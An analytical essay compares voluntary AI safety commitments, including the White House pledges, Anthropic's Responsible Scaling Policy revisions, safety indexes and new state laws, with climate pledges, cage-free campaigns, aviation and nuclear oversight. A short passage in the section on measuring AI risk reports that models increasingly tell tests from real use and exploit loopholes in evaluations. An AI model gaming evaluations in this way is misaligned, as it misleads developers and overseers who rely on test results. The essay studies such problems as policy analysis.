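In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, for example, to red-team their models, which means having people attack them to find weaknesses. They also promised to protect their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model.

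The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House took up three pages and did not state what would count as keeping them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each of the 16 companies had met them by the end of 2024. They first had to decide what the wording required. For example, the companies had promised to empower their "trust and safety teams", and the researchers gave a point if a company identified such a team and showed that it had adequate resources or the authority to act. Only Google and Inflection earned the point.

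Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them, compared with about 50% if they had scored by coin toss. Wang and colleagues identify the ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreement. Even scores the two researchers agreed on could be odd. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

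They recommend that each commitment should state a specific goal and the evidence that would show it had been reached. For instance, "we will red-team our models before release" might become:

> Before we release a new model, outside specialists will spend at least 500 hours trying to make it help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Within 30 days of the release, we will publish who they were, how long they spent and what they found.

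They also recommend fitting commitments to companies' roles. The highest average score was 92%, for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of the companies don't make models that produce either and mostly got the points automatically. Here too, an easy promise led to a high fulfilment rate.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found similar problems in AI companies' safety frameworks. OpenAI's first framework described its risk thresholds as "speculative", and Anthropic wrote that it "may also solicit" outside advice before making final decisions. A reviewer could not find a company in breach of such a promise. The researchers suggest replacing these clauses with if-then commitments, which state the conditions under which the company must act.

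Climate research moderately supports this lesson. Net zero pledges became more complete after standard-setters published their criteria, but nobody has shown that emissions fell faster as a result. Vague rules can also lead companies to delete their claims, as Canada's greenwashing law did.

### Fix a measure

Anthropic published the first frontier AI safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted mainly of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. If it could not do so in time, it would pause.

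Anthropic (2026) reported that these thresholds, which had seemed measurable, turned out to be "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. The evidence was still unclear after a large laboratory trial that Anthropic supported, partly because more powerful models come out before such studies finish. Anthropic introduced the stricter safeguards anyway in May 2025, as a precaution.

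The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger action on AI risks, recommends in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk. It gives OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta similar advice. Numerical thresholds would make breaches easier to spot, but Anthropic's experience suggests that scientists don't yet know which numbers would separate a dangerous model from a safe one, so a company could pass a precise test that measures the wrong thing.

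The climate evidence also suggests that expectations for precise commitments should be modest. Many companies fell behind on numerical targets for plastic, and BP dropped a precise target for oil and gas production. Even reported emissions, which have an agreed unit, depend heavily on the accounting method.

A company that can't yet measure an outcome can still promise an action that others can check. The furniture maker, for example, could name a date for its sawmill data. Similarly, an AI developer that can't say how dangerous its next model will be could promise to run particular tests by a certain date and publish the results.

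It is simpler to measure whether companies name the risks they face. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for 24 kinds of AI risk. Of the largest 100 companies, 32% acknowledged none of them, and the researchers estimate that the share among the largest 1,000 is 62%. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones.

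Seventy-one of the 100 largest companies described some safeguards, but they rarely connected a safeguard to a particular risk, so readers couldn't tell whether the safeguards dealt with the most serious risks. Saeri and colleagues propose a three-tier reporting scheme, adapted partly from climate reporting. Every large company would report on a short common list of risks, such as cyberattacks that use AI. Each would then add the risks its industry is most exposed to, and those its role in AI makes it responsible for. A bank that uses AI agents, for example, would report on cyberattacks, fraud and the risks of agents interacting with each other.

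The survey omits OpenAI and Anthropic because the researchers sampled companies by stock market value and neither was publicly traded. It also can't show what companies do about the risks they name. Studies of climate language give reason for caution in judging companies' actions by how specific their reports are, because large emitters often wrote more specific reports than small ones.

### Check delivery as well as the promise

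In their published paper, Wang and colleagues report that the 16 companies met an average of 52% of the White House indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (A table in the preprint puts this average at 23%. The difference comes from Palantir, which has full marks in the table but appears in the text among the 11 companies with zero.)

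A company with a low score may still have kept its commitments, because the researchers counted only evidence that companies had published, and seven of the eight commitments did not require companies to publish anything. A company may also have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. But for each of the three indicators on weights, at least one company published evidence of meeting it, so some disclosure is possible.

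The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The forum publishes guidance on safety practices, which may have helped. But the commitments also fitted its members best, so the gap could be a selection effect. The first companies to sign averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the second group. The researchers suspect a selection effect here too, because they think the early signatories' existing practices were closer to the commitments.

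Wang and colleagues conclude that the commitments' main design flaw was that nobody had to monitor or report on them. They suggest that companies publish a report after about six months, listing what they did for each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway. Whether a company would have acted anyway is the hardest part to check, as it is with emissions cuts.

Homewood and colleagues propose compliance reviews, in which independent outsiders assess whether an AI company is following its own safety framework. They expect reviews to help because employees in other fields tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and sometimes tell auditors about problems they have hidden from senior managers. Reviews could also show competitors that a rival is following its rules, which might reduce the pressure to release models before testing them.

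The reviews could also cause harm, because a reviewer could leak what it learns about a company's security. The researchers cite a count of 247 security incidents involving third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. In one, an insider at Amazon Web Services found a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach the bank Capital One's data. Reviewers may also go easy on a client they want to keep, and employees may stay silent to protect their jobs or bonuses. Companies can reduce these problems by logging which files reviewers open, interviewing staff anonymously, and choosing a reviewer that sells them no other services.

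The researchers describe three versions of a review:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the four largest accounting firms | The accounting firm and a firm that tests AI models | The accounting firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Documents on how the company intends to govern itself | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also daily operations and technical systems |
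| Method | Check against the framework as written | Turn the framework into a short list of controls | Turn it into a full list of controls |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company falls short | No delay to its plans | It delays some actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays some actions until it complies in key areas |
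| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Like Responsible Care's certification, the minimalist version is mainly a review of documents. A company could pass it and gain good publicity. The other two versions would give outsiders much more information, but they cost more and carry a greater risk of leaks.

A compliance review does not establish whether a company's framework is good enough, a question Homewood and colleagues treat separately as "adequacy". A company with an undemanding framework would pass easily. SBTi's old rules had the opposite gap, since they covered companies' targets but not their results. AI companies would need checks on adequacy and compliance to avoid both gaps.

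Climate research gives limited support for outside checks. Companies that paid for assurance cut their emissions faster, but they may have been more serious about cutting them from the start. Similarly, the AI companies that volunteer first for compliance reviews could be the ones that need them least.

### Report misses and record withdrawals

Eight of the 16 White House signatories published accounts of how they had acted on their commitments. Wang and colleagues disagreed with some of these accounts. For example, Meta counted public documents about its models as sharing information with other companies and governments. Salesforce counted a programme that pays people for reporting security flaws, without stating that the programme covered its AI systems. The researchers praised Anthropic's format, a web page that lists each commitment next to the actions taken. This format makes missing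 entries easier to notice, but the company still decides what to write.

Evidence from climate pledges strongly supports the need for progress reports on AI safety commitments, because far more companies stopped reporting on their 2020 climate targets than admitted missing them. Staying silent was safer than admitting a miss, which helps explain why voluntary reports tend to leave out failures.

AI companies have mostly changed their promises before the moment came to keep or break them. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, describe the main changes:

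| | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Anthropic implied that it would pause | Anthropic no longer implies this |
| Security against theft by governments | A commitment for future models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Competitors' behaviour | Anthropic could weaken its safeguards if competitors had weaker ones | Anthropic will strengthen them if others do, or if it has a clear lead |
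| Plans for future safety work | Broad standards, largely undefined | A published roadmap of specific, non-binding goals |
| Regular reporting | Documents on each model | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months |

Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. It attributed the rewrite to the ambiguous thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and future requirements that it could not meet alone. One of those requirements was security against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND had judged "currently not possible". Anthropic also said it faced a collective action problem, because if it paused while others carried on, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

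Williams and Freund were "rather negative" at first but became more positive. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it won't follow. Anthropic's old policy also discouraged honesty, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have obliged the company to take expensive measures or pause.

Critics' concerns are also substantial. A public promise to pause made it more embarrassing to release a model without enough safeguards, and an actual pause would have been a strong warning to governments. A report in which Anthropic calls the risk too high and then justifies the release won't have the same effect. Anthropic also sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and it needs outside review of its risk reports only in narrow circumstances. Companies that copied the original policy may now copy the retreat but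 not the new reports.

Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought, because a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the promise was binding, and that some people now trust its commitments less. Some net zero pledges have the same fault, with a clear promise in the headline and its limits in a footnote.

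Anthropic announced the change openly, before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its commitment. That is better than dropping a target without comment, as many companies did with climate targets. But readers have to compare the old and new versions to see what changed, and Anthropic updated the policy again by 26 May. Most American companies with emissions targets revised one before its final year, so AI companies will probably keep revising their safety commitments too.

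In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause if they approached certain danger levels. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June and a survey of the companies. They gave Anthropic a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

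The index has clear limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Four companies, including Mistral, did not answer the survey. Mistral objects that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights, whose customers can build in their own safety controls. But anyone can check the finding about the pause pledges by comparing old and new versions of the companies' policies.

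A single grade is a poor way to show that a company has withdrawn a commitment. Anthropic got a C+ in the previous edition of the index, before it dropped the implied promise to pause, and a C+ again afterwards. The later edition urged Anthropic to reverse the change, but also gave its safety framework a B-, the best grade of any company. The reviewers may have thought that the new reports made up for the lost promise, or other indicators may have improved.

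None of these writers proposes a public register of withdrawn AI commitments, though their findings support creating one. SBTi's public record of removed net zero commitments provides a model. It kept the promises from disappearing unnoticed, but it did not make the companies set new targets.

### From voluntary promises to rules

Saeri and colleagues compare AI risk reporting today with climate reporting before common frameworks existed. They say companies first reported in inconsistent formats, and researchers collected and measured the results. The Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) then published a common framework in 2017, and governments later made reporting mandatory. They see their survey as the measurement step for AI. They cite the 8% fall in British listed companies' emissions after Britain required them to publish their figures as evidence that mandates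 work.

The order of events does not quite fit this account. Britain's reporting requirement began in 2013, four years before the TCFD's voluntary framework, so the fall in emissions can't have come from moving through these stages in turn. Companies that supported the framework also wrote more vaguely about climate than others did. The climate evidence is therefore stronger for mandatory reporting than for the voluntary framework that is supposed to come before it.

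Suvrat Dhanorkar, who studies corporate sustainability, also wants to go beyond voluntary promises. In *Companies Are Hyping AI the Same Way They Talked Up Sustainability*, published by Katie Couric Media, he argues that AI washing thrives because of a lack of common standards, duties to disclose important effects, outside verification and enforcement. By 2023 organisations had published more than 200 sets of AI guidelines, much as every company once measured sustainability in its own way. He writes that companies routinely ignored reputational pressure when profits were at stake, but changed when they faced legal penalties.

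Research has found that investors and journalists rarely reacted to missed emissions targets, which supports Dhanorkar's view of reputation. His examples of penalties are weaker evidence because neither was for a broken pledge. Volkswagen paid more than $30 billion for cheating on emissions tests, and BP paid billions for an oil spill. He cites the EU's reporting directive for 50,000 companies as a model, but the EU has since excluded most of them. He also warns that such measures need lasting political support.

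In ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI should be a top priority for impact investors*, Dan Firger, a climate finance adviser, draws more cautious lessons for investors. His firm interviewed dozens of people who helped build the main climate finance initiatives. He attributes the initiatives' successes to backing from financial regulators, a simple message that climate change was a business issue, and being introduced gradually over a decade. He thinks they then drifted from financial risks into wider social and political causes, which helped provoke a backlash. He also thinks that too many overlapping schemes confused investors.

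Firger therefore advises investors to cite financial risk to justify their demands on AI, and to work through financial regulators rather than technology ministries. He says they shouldn't wait for an AI version of the TCFD, because climate finance needed decades of groundwork while new AI models come out within months. Investors could start with definitions and measures that are good enough.

The collapse of the banking alliance supports Firger's warning about political backlash. It does less to show that mission creep was to blame, because the lawmakers who attacked the alliance alleged antitrust violations, and looser climate goals didn't keep the banks in. The advice to stay with financial risk also has a drawback. Saeri and colleagues point out that companies left to choose what they report tend to cover risks to their own finances and neglect risks to the public, and the most severe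 AI risks are largely risks to the public. Firger published his research with the Omidyar Network, which has invested in Anthropic, so a backer of the research has a stake in how investors treat AI developers.

Anthropic and researchers at GovAI both credit AI companies' voluntary safety frameworks with informing California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, which require or expect developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. These rules make it harder for a developer to have no framework. But if the law mainly holds a company to what it has written, its lawyers may advise it to promise less, just as greenwashing laws led some companies to delete environmental claims.

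## Where does the comparison between climate pledges and AI safety commitments break down?

Climate pledges and AI safety commitments are both voluntary promises that outsiders find hard to check, but they aim to prevent very different kinds of harm. Some of the differences make the lessons from climate pledges apply more strongly to AI, while others make them apply less or not at all.

### AI risk has no equivalent of a tonne

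A company's shortfall on an emissions target can be measured in tonnes. Accounting choices can change the figure a great deal, but the company, its auditors and its critics are arguing about the same quantity. Nobody has a unit for the chance that an AI model will help someone make a biological weapon, or an inventory method for adding up such risks across a company's models. In the foreword to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), India's technology minister calls global risk management frameworks "still immature" and notes the shortage of quantitative benchmarks.

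The tests that AI developers depend on are becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss a dangerous capability. Volkswagen's cars also ran more cleanly during emissions tests, but engineers had to write software to make them do so. An AI model can learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, so even an honest developer could publish misleading results.

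Catastrophic risk from AI is harder to measure than emissions. This weakens the lesson that companies should commit to a fixed measure of progress, at least when it measures outcomes. Suppose a developer promised to keep the risk of a catastrophe below one in a million per year. The pledge would look specific, but outsiders couldn't check it. Accounting choices can change a company's reported emissions by about a factor of two, while two honest experts could easily disagree about a model's risk by a factor of a hundred.

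### Promising actions instead of outcomes

A developer can still promise specific actions, such as running certain tests by a set date. The goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap vary in how easily outsiders could check them. One is to launch "moonshot" research projects on security, and almost any new security project could be given that label. Another is to develop a way of attacking its own models that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme find together. Outsiders could judge whether Anthropic had met this second goal if it published both sets of findings.

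Climate standards have also moved towards action targets, such as SBTi's new option of promising to choose better suppliers. If the furniture maker kept such a promise but its sawmills' emissions didn't fall, somebody could later find out by measuring them. Nobody can check safety tests in a similar way, short of waiting for an accident. Specifying actions is therefore more important for AI, because developers can specify little else, but it is also harder to tell which actions are useful.

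A safety case is a compromise between a numerical target and a list of actions. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. An AI developer might argue that its chatbot can't help with biological weapons because filters block the relevant answers, and then report how often testers got past the filters. A critic could challenge either the reasoning or the evidence, much as outsiders could dispute a company's feasibility analysis under ISO's draft net zero standard.

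Anthropic had committed to writing a similar document, an "affirmative case", once its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 of its policy drops this commitment. It instead recommends that the whole industry produce a "strong argument" at a later threshold.

### How much can one company's lapse matter?

Suppose the furniture maker misses its 2035 target by 25,000 tonnes. That is about one two-millionth of annual world emissions, and the company could make up for it by cutting more the following year. Climate harm builds up from the emissions of many companies over decades, so no single missed target matters much.

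An AI developer might cause serious harm with one lapse and be unable to reverse it. If thieves copy a model's weights, the developer can't get them back. Jiang and colleagues propose that companies publish their emissions results on dates set in advance. This suits a harm that accumulates, but it is less useful for AI, because a yearly review might not reveal that a company had skipped its tests until months after the model reached users. Checking whether companies keep their commitments matters even more for AI, but the checks have to come before release.

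### Would cage-free campaigns work on AI companies?

Animal advocacy groups got food companies to promise cage-free eggs and, mostly, to keep their promises. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky argued that a similar approach could work for AI. He co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic.

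When Open Philanthropy became interested in farm animals, many activists were handing out vegan leaflets or hoping for a ban on factory farming. It funded campaigners who asked companies for pledges instead, and companies often agreed quickly once others had. Karnofsky considers this Open Philanthropy's most successful programme. He thinks laws would have had larger effects, but companies were far easier to change than governments. The campaigns worked because the measures were cheap for companies and still helped the hens. He wants people to look for AI safety measures that are also both cheap and helpful.

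Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic, since he is married to its president, but he points out weaknesses in his own analogy. AI companies are bigger and probably more willing to ignore protesters. He expects pressure to work mainly through news coverage that affects which companies talented people want to join, and he thinks campaigners would have to put more of their effort into deciding what to ask for. He sees no way to reach low risk without government policy.

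Karnofsky's interviewer doubted that bad publicity would be enough, since Elon Musk's company xAI was still hiring after a recent update led its model to identify as Hitler. Karnofsky replied that some food companies also have poor standards, and that the campaigns were still worth running.

A more basic objection is that an egg campaign doesn't need every company to take part. If one restaurant chain buys cage-free eggs for a few months, some hens benefit whatever the other chains do. But one AI developer without safeguards might undo the work of all the others, even if the lapse were brief. The interviewer raised a version of this problem, that a would-be terrorist could look for the least careful model. Karnofsky answered that careful companies can spread their safety measures to others, and that the side with most of the resources usually wins. Most places have law and order, for instance,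 even though criminals ignore rules that bind the police. He acknowledged that there would be a problem if the least responsible companies were not behind the others.

The value of partial success depends on the type of risk. If five developers each have an independent 2% chance a year of causing a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident that year is 9.6%. If campaigners persuade four of them to take precautions that cut their risk to 0.5% each, the chance falls to 3.9%. But if a terrorist needs help from only one model, and the fifth company's model is as capable as the rest, the other four companies' safeguards achieve very little. The cage-free lesson may therefore apply to accidents but hardly to misuse.

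A food company can work out in advance how much more cage-free eggs will cost, and it has a reason to give in if the campaign would cost it more. An AI developer can also estimate the cost of hiring testers, but it can't put a limit on its losses from pausing while its competitors carry on, because it might lose its place in the market for good. Campaigners are therefore more likely to win tests and published reports than a promise to pause. Competition could also give them some leverage, because losing a few good engineers hurts a company more when its rivals are close behind.

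### A few companies in a race

Thousands of companies have climate targets, but Bengio and colleagues count only 12 that published or updated frontier AI safety frameworks in 2025. NewClimate Institute can assess only 20 to 25 companies at a time. A similar team could cover every AI developer with a framework, so outside checks are easier to carry out in AI. But researchers couldn't use the methods that gave the best evidence on climate targets, because a dozen companies are too few to match adopters with similar companies that made no commitment.

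Competition between so few companies also increases the pressure to drop a promise that slows development, as Anthropic did with its implied promise to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no AI company can slow down alone without regulation. A furniture maker that overspends on clean heating loses some money, but an AI company that pauses could see rivals make its products obsolete within months.

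AI companies could agree to slow down together if they were all reluctant to race. Karnofsky doubts that they are, because he thinks many of the people involved don't believe in the risks or don't want to slow down. If he is right, a joint pledge would bind only the cautious companies. Companies such as BP have already abandoned climate promises that became expensive, and voluntary AI safety commitments are probably even more fragile.

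Having few competitors makes conditional promises more practical. Anthropic, for example, has promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. A company with thousands of competitors could hardly keep track of them all. But joint promises by rivals can bring antitrust trouble, as the Net-Zero Banking Alliance found.

### When should a threshold change?

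A company with a climate target knows roughly what it has to do, because the need to balance emissions and removals has been clear since about 2009. AI developers set thresholds for models that don't exist yet. Anthropic's policy now defines its threshold for automated research as a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The old policy also had an earlier threshold, based on the work of an entry-level researcher. Both are hard to test and may look crude in a few years.

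Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of these policies, argues that companies should publish an early version and improve it, as they do with products, because a company that could never change its first version would publish nothing or something very vague. He also thinks some early commitments were mistaken. For example, he sees little reason to emphasise the danger of a lone terrorist stealing a model's weights, since anyone with the resources to run the stolen model would probably have an easier way to do harm. His argument weakens the lesson about fixed terms, especially for thresholds several generations of models away.

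Karnofsky goes further and says he is moving towards vaguer commitments, because they leave a company free to choose its methods while people still ask whether it is meeting them. The climate evidence gives reason to doubt that people will ask, since vague commitments multiplied for a decade and few people outside companies asked what had happened even to the precise ones. His own best example also involves a demanding rule. After Anthropic adopted its first policy, the security team said it couldn't comply without more staff, and it got them. A promise to "take security seriously" would have given the team a weaker argument. Karnofsky's case is stronger on methods, because a promise to use one particular control may be out of date within a year even if the goal hasn't changed.

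Flexibility also gives companies an excuse to weaken their commitments. Only one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy, the ambiguity of its thresholds, has to do with better understanding of the risks. The others, such as the hostile political environment, resemble the reasons companies give for weakening climate targets. Because Anthropic stated its reasons, outsiders can judge each one separately, which they can't do when a company drops a target without explanation.

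The blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, describes the change as abandoning many previous commitments and treats it as a question of trust. In his defence of the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky points to the policy's escape clause but acknowledges that readers could easily get the impression that the policy was binding. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of his post were still arguing about what such commitments had meant, which makes the revision hard to judge. One quoted an early description that promised delays "if needed", and found it odd to read this as "unless competitors carry on".

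Developers can at least keep a record of changes to their safety policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a dated changelog that lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, four of them since version 3.0 came out in February. No public list exists of the 320 companies whose 2020 emissions targets disappeared. Even so, Williams and Freund noticed that version 3.0 removed radiological and nuclear risks without explaining why. California now requires large developers that make a material change to their framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Recording withdrawals matters more for AI, because safety thresholds will probably change more often than climate targets, and sometimes for good reasons.

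### State laws and climate assurance

Climate reporting was voluntary for decades before governments began to require it. American states have moved much faster on AI. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, a little over two years after Anthropic published the first safety framework. It requires large developers to publish their frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027 to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and give them 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines for a first violation reach $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue, while Canada's greenwashing law allowed penalties of 3%.

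The governor of Illinois signed a third law on 6 July, and Dougherty describes it as part of a push for states to build a national framework in place of federal rules (*Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, WGLT, 2026). Illinois copied much from California and New York but added a requirement for annual independent audits of developers' safety practices (Edinger, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). The audits start in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

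Illinois's audits may at first establish less than the word "audit" suggests. An emissions auditor can check a company's fuel bills against the GHG Protocol's rules. An AI safety auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it described, but has no accepted standard for judging whether those tests were good enough. Anthropic already has a third party review its main procedural commitments every year, so the first audits may add little at the companies already most willing to be checked and more at the others.

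Tomar attributes the 8% fall in American plants' emissions under mandatory reporting to managers comparing themselves with competitors. Managers can't compare AI safety frameworks that way because the frameworks don't reduce to a number, so the 8% fall is weaker evidence for mandatory disclosure in AI. Incident reports could eventually provide a number, but a company that reports many incidents might just be more honest.

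### Aviation and nuclear power as alternatives

Aviation and nuclear power resemble AI in ways that furniture and oil do not, because a single failure can be disastrous and relatively few companies run the dangerous equipment. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw four lessons from each industry in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*. They argue that voluntary initiatives can play an important part in AI safety by using companies' expertise, and make five recommendations for industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum and two for national regulators.

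They chose two industries where such groups had been key to improving safety, which creates its own selection effect. The chemical industry's Responsible Care code was also voluntary, and its members' pollution got worse relative to that of similar plants. The American nuclear industry went further in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, when its operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades plants. The grades affect what operators pay for insurance, and a government regulator can close a plant. Operators also had a reason to police each other, since another accident could have turned the public against all of them. AI developers may share that fear, but they stand to gain far more than nuclear operators do by getting ahead of each other.

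Aviation offers a way to learn from failures that companies would rather hide. In CircleID's *SAFE for Whom*, a pilot describes the confidential system that American pilots use to report their own mistakes. The system protected pilots' identities and gave them limited immunity for accidental violations they reported promptly. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, has proposed a similar exchange for reports of AI security incidents. Companies that missed climate targets had no such protection, and the few that spoke openly about missing them were the only ones whose failures made the news. However, outsiders can't use confidential reports to judge whether a company kept its promises, so AI developers would still need to publish how well they met their commitments.

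Nuclear power has also influenced proposals about who should pay for a disaster. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes work on nuclear liability law, which often makes the operator responsible, limits its liability and requires insurance or government backing. Such a rule would be hard to apply to climate pledges, because nobody can trace a flood to one company's missed target. If investigators could trace an AI disaster to one developer, its insurers would have a reason to check its safety measures beforehand.

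These precedents don't solve the measurement problem either. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) calls aviation and clinical trials useful but imperfect models, because AI changes quickly and people disagree more about what to measure than about whether an aircraft is airworthy. An airliner can fly for decades after regulators approve its design, while an AI model may be out of date before researchers finish a long safety study. Aviation regulators can also refuse to let an aircraft fly, whereas the three state laws mainly require AI developers to publish and report information and, in Illinois, to undergo audits. Much of what a developer has to do before releasing a model therefore still depends on its own promises.
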